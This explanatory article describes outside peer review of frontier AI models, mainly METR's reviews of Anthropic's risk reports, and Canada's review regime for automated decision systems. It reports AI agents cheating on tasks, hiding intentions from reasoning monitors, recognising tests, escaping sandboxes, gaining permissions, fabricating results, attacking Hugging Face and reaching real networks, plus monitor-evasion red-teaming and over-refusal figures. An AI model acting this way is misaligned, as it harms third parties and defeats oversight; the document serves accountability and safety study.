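# Technical Peer Review of AI Systems by Outside Experts, and Whether It Can Replace Governance

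## What is technical peer review of an AI system?

In a technical peer review of an AI system, experts who did not build the system examine it, or the evidence about it, and report a reasoned judgement. AI companies commission such reviews of their models, and public bodies ask for them before using a system on the public. The reviewers, also called assessors, may come from a nonprofit, a consultancy, a university or a government institute.

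A case from May 2026 shows the basic form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had argued in a report dated February that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the argument and some non-public material, then published its judgment that the conclusion was right but the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

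### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Deployment means using a system in a particular setting, where it affects particular people. This includes use inside the developer's own company. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers might use certain dangerous systems only in-house, where nobody can learn about them by testing public products.

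A system card is one of three kinds of document from which outsiders learn most of what they know about a frontier model. The developer publishes it with the model to report its tests and safeguards. System cards often include summaries of outside assessors' findings, which the assessors don't always write alone. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

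A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the argument ends with an overall assessment of risk. A reader who rejects one claim can see which other parts of the argument depend on it.

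A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), written for an association of AI developers, describes how these frameworks usually work. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If the model does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

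### Evaluation, review, audit, licence

People use "testing", "assessment" and "auditing" almost interchangeably for outside scrutiny of AI, and so run together four activities that answer different questions.

An evaluation is a test that produces new evidence about what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5 to examine with their own methods. Testers in cybersecurity and biosafety got versions with and without safeguards, so they could probe the model's underlying capabilities. Several groups could also read the model's written reasoning, which can show whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

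In peer review in the strict sense, reviewers assess whether evidence that somebody else has produced supports the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several depths of review. Reviewers may re-run a developer's tests to see whether the results hold. They may ask whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures. For example, a quiz about pathogens might measure knowledge of general microbiology but reveal little about the ability to build a weapon. Reviewers may also check the whole argument from the results to the safety conclusion for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

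OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, rather than run their own. It worried that a malicious user might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so its staff retrained it that way to find the worst case. Few groups outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so the assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations.

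An audit checks claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a formal conclusion. For the gravest risks, such a standard may not exist yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. On this view, it is too early to talk of auditing, and outside investigators should for now do ordinary science by forming hypotheses about the risk, gathering evidence in inventive ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Brundage and colleagues, who are much keener on audits, also write that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

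Licensing means giving permission, which requires authority, and an assessor does not gain authority by being right. METR agreed with Anthropic in May, but it had no power to permit anything, or to forbid anything if it had disagreed. Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that producing evidence and weighing it call for very different skills, and doubts that any one organisation should do both. Someone who breaks into computer systems for a living, for example, has no special skill at judging a company's overall risk. Shlegeris also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts and companies to report the rest, so whoever weighs all the evidence will usually be several steps removed from whoever ran a given test.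 Of thirteen entries in Shlegeris's table of real and proposed assessments, six generate facts, five analyse evidence and only two do both.

The point about skills seems right, but the May case is evidence against a strict division of labour. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its own test results helped it reach a better answer. METR has continued to combine review with its own investigation. In November, it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its own investigation of the question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

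Outside experts began by testing models and only later reviewed developers' arguments about safety. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4, in 2023. Government institutes in Britain and the United States then began testing models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of a pilot risk report in which Anthropic argued that the danger of sabotage by its models was very low. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents inside their own companies, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies had pledged in a White House accord to work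 with outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's.

### How it differs from journal review

The term "peer review" comes from science, where an editor chooses reviewers to advise on an author's work and then decides whether to publish it. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' guidance, *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, an editor can reject an article at any time before publication, even after accepting it.

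Reviews of frontier models have no editor. The developer writes the report, chooses the assessor, decides what the assessor may see and decides what to do about the advice. It may also control what the assessor publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions, but a journal author normally has no such power over a referee's report. Independence, the assessor's freedom from the assessed party, therefore covers money, appointment, scope and publication, and an assessor can be independent in one of these without the others.

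Journal reviewers mostly read the manuscript. An AI assessor's access, meaning what it may see and use, varies much more and can include the model, its internals, company documents and staff. For the May review, Anthropic gave METR additional non-public materials, and METR also used some non-public information it had received for an earlier review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report.

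Journals differ on whether reviewers stay anonymous. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) includes the usual argument for anonymity, that it encourages candour. Reviewers of frontier models generally work under their organisation's name and often under their own. Anonymity would be hard to maintain anyway, since few organisations can do the work and the developer has to give them access. Naming reviewers lets the public know whose judgement it is relying on, but the reviewer has to be frank about a company whose cooperation it may want again.

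Technical peer review of an AI system is more like the review that a US government agency commissions of its own scientific drafts than like journal peer review. In both cases, the party under review selects the reviewers. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in its bulletin on agency reviews, therefore requires agencies to address conflicts of interest and, for the most influential assessments, to publish the reviewers' names, their written instructions, their reports and the agency's response. OpenAI voluntarily published replies on gpt-oss that resemble part of what OMB requires.

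The timing also differs. A journal's reviewers report before publication, while METR's May review appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. METR could still get the report corrected, but it was too late to advise on the release.

### From measurement to follow-up

Five steps lead from a test to its consequences, and the May case can illustrate each of them.

1. Measurement establishes what a model can do, how it behaves and how people use it. Anthropic's staff survey belongs here, as do METR's tests.
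2. An estimate of risk turns the measurements into a view of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. "Very low" is such an estimate, and METR's chief complaint was that the survey could not support it.
3. A judgement of acceptability settles whether anyone should run a risk of that size. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was very low. Whether very low is low enough, for people who would share in a catastrophe and had no say in the matter, is a further question.
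4. A decision follows: somebody with the power to do so releases the model, restricts it, delays it or stops work on it.
5. Follow-up means checking that promised changes happen, and reopening the matter when the model or its use changes. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report, and undertook to publish again if the revision materially affected its opinion.

The third step requires governance judgement: deciding which risks are acceptable, for whom, for what purpose and on whose authority. The first two steps can produce an adverse finding, meaning a reported result that points to a safety problem or an unsupported safety claim. Such a finding protects people only once someone acts on it in the last two steps.

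The steps overlap. When a developer sets a threshold in its safety framework, it judges in advance what is acceptable, and experts then have to apply that judgement. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models under review had been low, but this did not settle which rule applied, because METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

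Even the estimate can involve a policy choice. Shlegeris asks what an assessor should do when a developer withholds information. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer with something bad to hide gains by hiding it. If the assessor assumes the worst, the developer loses that advantage, but nobody can then take the estimate at face value. Technical expertise can't settle which approach to use, because the two serve different purposes.

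### The claim that review is enough

The substitution claim is that good enough expert review makes separate governance unnecessary. The claim is strongest when assessors have full access, have no financial tie to the developer, and are free to publish. Suppose they also find out what a model can do and estimate the harm correctly. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about these facts, and once they are known, the right decision will often be obvious. For example, hardly anyone wants to release a model that lets an amateur build a biological weapon, or to block one that poses no such danger.

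The findings also would not need a regulator to give them force. Brundage and colleagues describe how insurers could use audits to set premiums, government buyers could require them, and a company that had relied on one could use it to show a court that it took reasonable care. A regulator would add delay and a second opinion from people who know less.

The idea is attractive because outside experts can offer skill and speed. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that society need not rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Public rule-making is slower. OMB first proposed its peer review bulletin in September 2003 and issued the final text in December 2004, after two rounds of public comment. Under the one-year definition above, a model could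 stop counting as frontier in that time.

The leading advocates of outside assessment do not claim that it can replace governance. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing complements regulation rather than replacing it, and the Frontier Model Forum says the same about companies' internal governance. OMB states that "accountable agency officials must make the final decisions." These positions don't refute the claim, because the argument from reviewers' skill and speed may also apply to decisions, not just measurement. The claim is weakest when it moves from estimating a risk to accepting it, because skill at estimating a danger doesn't give anyone the standing to accept it on other people's behalf. A defender can reply that officials who cannot follow a technical review will sign whatever the reviewers recommend, in which case the reviewers are already governing.

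## How is a frontier model reviewed by outsiders?

The most detailed published accounts of outside review involve one assessor, METR, and one developer, Anthropic. They show what a willing developer and an experienced assessor can do together, which may be quite different from what usually happens.

### Forms of outside review

OpenAI uses independent evaluations (as with GPT-5), reviews of method (as with gpt-oss), and probing by subject experts. These experts try the model on problems from their field and judge how much it would help someone who meant harm. A virologist might notice that an answer is correct but useless in the lab, or wrong in a way that a beginner could easily fix, and a multiple-choice score wouldn't show either. But another virologist might judge the same answers differently, so the results are harder to repeat.

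The Frontier Model Forum names three purposes for outside assessment. Confirmation means checking that a developer's result is right. Robustness means adding evidence from elsewhere, so that a conclusion doesn't depend on a single test. Supplementation means bringing in knowledge or skills that the developer lacks.

Government institutes also test models, and testing a capable agent can evidently be dangerous in itself. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were off and an internet connection was on, as was the institute's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published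 an incident report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own study of the model's behaviour on 23 October, alongside an independent report. The institute has since stopped leaving the internet on.

Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their in-house alignment tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some factual tests, while its own reasoning models declined less often and got more wrong. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests, and that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better. Rival developers have staff and equipment that most outside groups lack, but they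 also have a commercial interest in the results. In this exercise, neither company tested the other's unreleased models.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, shows how an engagement before release can run.

Under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, METR did a preliminary assessment limited to the model's ability to do AI research and development. For ten business days, METR could give the model tasks and read its reasoning. Anthropic also shared the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about its capabilities and factors relevant to controlling it, and let METR interview a member of the staff team that follows AI research and development.

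METR then ran a small number of its own tests. In one, the model was asked to carry out open-ended research and write it up. Another was a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A third tested reasoning about concepts. The tests supplemented METR's main evidence, which was the information from Anthropic and what METR already knew about earlier models.

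That balance probably resulted from an evaluation in June, when METR (2026) tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the limit. It wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When an assessor's tests are too easy to find a model's limits, the assessor has to rely on the developer's information, and the evaluation becomes more like a review.

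After the testing and reading, the summary was drafted, edited, and published in the system card alongside the company's own results.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have followed a similar course, except that they begin with a document instead of a model.

### The sabotage pilot of October 2025

In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It argued that the risk was very low, though not negligible, by examining nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also gave three general reasons for thinking all nine unlikely: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted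 across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its internal critics, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. METR's most useful tool was an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its assessment to rest on. In it, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and that METR's version could perform about as well as the one Anthropic's staff used.

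One item concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which would hide them from anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the report could not have prompted that correction, because Anthropic itself was mistaken about its training.

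To check whether the checklist answers were honest, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic called for volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

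METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two reasons. Its main objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model which could not conceal complex thinking could not be concealing bad goals either. METR replied that concealing a goal might take hardly any thinking. The model could have learned in training, as a kind of instinct, to keep quiet about such goals or to recognise a test, and then its written reasoning would look innocent. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, but that reassurance depended on the model's limits and would not apply to a more capable one.

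The review changed the report a good deal. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic dealt with more than 11 of the original issues.

### Sabotage again, with a stronger model

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6, with eight pathways and four general claims. This time METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the internal critics' review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible.

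METR was less sure of the supporting claims. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and METR marked itself "uncertain" about this. This claim matters because a test that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them. METR expected that models could recognise staged scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour.

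Other testing had also found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. None of this was as serious as a hidden dangerous goal, but it suggested that Anthropic's tests could miss problems.

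Private correspondence with Anthropic eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. METR had found what it rated a significant problem with Anthropic's evidence that its training tasks did not reward power-seeking. It downgraded the problem to minor after Anthropic described further scans of those tasks and a basic human check of the 4% on which its scan had failed to run. Another exchange concerned SHADE-Arena, a test of how well a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had scored well above earlier models, but Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the score but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

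METR (2026) published two versions of this review. After seeing METR's first draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues from the review. METR recommends reading the version that covers Anthropic's original report.

One of METR's remaining complaints was about the evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to support its claim that the model could not replace a researcher. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities and thought better tests were still feasible.

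### Automated research: the review of May 2026

The same survey was at the centre of METR's next review. The report under review was a different one, Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026, and the danger was that a model might automate research and development. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's argument comes down to four steps:

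1. After follow-up questions, no surveyed employee believed that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements in tools.
2. Opus 4.6 is therefore not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for research in other fields, so a model that cannot automate it probably cannot automate the others.
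4. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is therefore very low.

Anthropic used a survey because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so they could no longer distinguish a very capable model from a dangerous one.

#### What the survey could show

The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had ticked it immediately and been right, the chance could still have been nearly 50%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

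Five of them first gave a different answer. Three said that a replacement was likely within three months, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied high risk. Any employee who had misread the question in the other direction kept their original answer, so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk.

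The survey's wording may have biased the answers in the same direction. Its title referred to ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety framework, and its opening explained that the answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this effect minor but doubted more broadly whether people can judge such things at all. In its earlier experiment, experienced software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

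#### What the survey could not show

A perfect survey would still have left two gaps in the argument.

Anthropic extended its conclusion from AI research to every other field by assuming, without argument, that AI research would be automated early. METR thought this was likely, but suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields. It did not investigate this deeply itself because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

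The other gap is more serious because it concerns the question Anthropic asked, which was whether the model could fully replace a researcher. METR pointed out that AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while humans still chose the direction of the research. Progress could then speed up enormously and bring the dangers Anthropic was worried about, even though nobody had been fully replaced. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

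#### Why METR agreed anyway

Anthropic gave METR a supplementary document with an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. In correspondence, it added examples of the model's mistakes and more data on how staff used the model. This material lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to call the risk very low.

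The decisive outside evidence included METR's own tests and months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Without this evidence, METR wrote, it would likely have asked for much more information and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough.

Reviewers who assess a model before its release cannot draw on months of uneventful public use. METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that the risk was very low in May, but not the claim that Anthropic's argument was good enough in February, when the company was relying on its own evidence.

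#### The original and updated reviews

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April, seven weeks after the review began. METR based the original on the report as it stood that day and the updated version on how it expected the report to read after Anthropic's corrections.

The two versions have the same conclusion and most of the same objections. The updated version leaves out one significant issue and one minor one. The significant issue was that Anthropic had contacted five employees and counted a missing answer from one of them as a "no". METR's more accurate wording was that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to fix this, so it raised no objection in the updated review to how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

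METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the original. That seems right, since someone who read only the updated version would give Anthropic credit for a correction that METR had prompted. Comparing the two also shows that Anthropic could correct a miscounted answer by editing a sentence, but could not fix the answer scale or the choice of question without gathering new evidence.

### Four companies at once

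In a review of a risk report, the developer makes the argument and the assessor responds. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR made the argument itself. METR assessed the danger of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the month ending 16 March.

The companies let METR test internal models, read those models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how they keep agents under control. METR organised its findings by the means agents had for doing harm, their possible motives and their opportunities, as in a criminal case. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work. This sample was far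 larger than the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey, but the answers were still self-reported.

According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents broke out of restricted environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. But at Anthropic, at least, agents had limited opportunity to misbehave undetected. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company, playing a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors that could read those notes would have caught the plans almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find evading the monitors very hard,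 because AI agents have to do much of their planning in writing that monitors can read.

That conclusion depends on agents continuing to reason in readable text and on someone reading it. It also covers only the models of early 2026.

### Acceleration without full automation

In May, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. By the autumn, it was measuring that speed-up at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

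METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main public measurement uses an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

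This access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately but give readers different impressions, and nobody could have noticed the difference from the public report alone.

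METR called it only plausible that the mid-July models were past the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as reading the assessment to mean that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's own framework "has already been crossed".

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That reading is reasonable, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

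### The developer's power over the text

Companies' rights over the published text have varied from one engagement to the next.

| Engagement | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, October 2025 (METR) | Review the text before publication, on an informal understanding that this was only to protect confidential information | No changes by Anthropic |
| Sabotage, March 2026 (METR) | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
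| Automated research, May 2026 (METR) | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 (Backlist) | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, with no editorial control | No redactions important to the conclusions, except where METR noted them |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (METR) | Edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 (METR) | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

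METR wrote in both March and May that it wanted to replace general vetoes with a right only to redact, and the November terms did this. The November review was also by far the most heavily redacted, because METR worked from raw internal data. In the earlier reviews, it had mostly judged arguments that Anthropic had already chosen to publish. An assessor can publish less of its reasoning when it relies on more of a company's secrets.

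### Investigating incidents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. Unlike a review of a risk report, an incident investigation examines harmful behaviour that has already happened. The investigators have to establish what the agents did and why, usually from enormous logs.

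OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. They could not question the model mainly involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said it had also closed to its own researchers. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used AI models to go through it, and OpenAI paid for the tokens, worth roughly $400,000. This introduced a new kind of error. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The AI that analysed the episode failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The investigators found no evidence that either AI had deliberately misled them. The model they used most had played a small part in the incident.

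After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish which models were involved, what the conditions were, and which safeguards were active.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic or its evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts. They included a fourth incident, from January, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment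 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing records for outside investigators can evidently lead a developer to find incidents it had missed, even before the investigation starts.

In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate these incidents. On 5 December, METR's front page, which shows only a selection of its work, featured its OpenAI investigation but no report on the incidents at Anthropic.

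## How is a system reviewed before it is used on the public?

Outside reviews of frontier models are voluntary for the developer, but Canada's federal government explicitly requires peer review before a department uses certain automated systems to help decide people's cases. The requirement is in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments. The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers decisions about permits, benefits, entry to Canada and government jobs, among others. Its scope depends on the kind of decision, not the technology, so even a system of simple fixed rules can fall under it.

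A Canadian reviewer also examines a single deployment, with a stated purpose and a known group of applicants, whereas METR asked whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe anywhere in the world. The usual danger in such a deployment is that the system treats some applicants wrongly.

### The Algorithmic Impact Assessment

A questionnaire determines how much scrutiny a system gets. The department completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second result. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data and about the impact on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points.

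If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the project falls into.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Approval to operate (2023 directive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None |
| 2: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | None |
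| 3: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | Deputy Head, the department's top official |
| 4: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts and two independent reports | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The deduction can lower the level of a project that scores just above a boundary. Suppose a project scores 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, which is level 2. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 40.8, or 24%. The project is now at level 1 and needs no peer review, so no outside reviewer has to check the precautions the department reported to earn the deduction. The same deduction would move a project with 95 risk points from level 3 to level 2, where the 2023 directive would no longer require the Deputy Head's approval or a human to make the final decision.

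The rule for unknown answers is also odd. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a precaution it can't confirm. But it is lax for risk questions, because a department that never found out whether its system could cause some harm gets a lower risk score than one that found that it could.

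### The procedure

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the details of the procedure. It was published in January 2025, nearly six years after the directive took effect. One of its main sources was a 2020 report by Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar on how peer review should work under the directive. They worked on the subject with a team at the University of Ottawa's robotics and AI ethics lab, according to the university's announcement of their contribution to the guide.

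The department chooses the reviewers. They may come from any level of government, a university, a civil society group or a private firm, and they normally need at least five years of relevant experience. The guide calls for both technical and ethical expertise. Because few people have both, it strongly recommends several reviewers, even where the directive requires only one. Reviewers have to disclose conflicts of interest, which the guide says include payment for the review.

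The department and the reviewer then sign an agreement on scope, deadlines and deliverables. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The review has to come early enough for the department to fix problems, but late enough for the reviewer to see the system that will actually launch. The department hands over documents on the system's purpose, data, performance, bias tests and security, and should point out any weaknesses it knows about, such as incomplete training data.

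The reviewer first checks the department's answers to the impact assessment questionnaire. If they need correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies, because the wrong level would mean the wrong requirements for everything else. This step is a useful check on the questionnaire's weaknesses, but it can't help when the department has already scored a project at level 1.

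After that, the reviewer works through a checklist covering data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the choice of model, risk management, governance, readiness for real use and staff training. Some items resemble an audit. For privacy, the reviewer confirms that the department has verified its legal authority to collect personal information and has consulted its privacy officials if it handles any. Other items require judgement about questions such as whether the model suits its purpose or whether the training data represents the people the system will assess.

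Reviewers don't have to repeat the department's tests, and the guide calls for access to the model only "where possible". Most of the work is therefore reviewing documents, which is closer to METR's reading of Anthropic's risk reports than to its tests of Claude Mythos 5. A good reviewer may notice if the department's bias test covered the wrong groups, but may have no way to find out if the department misreported the result.

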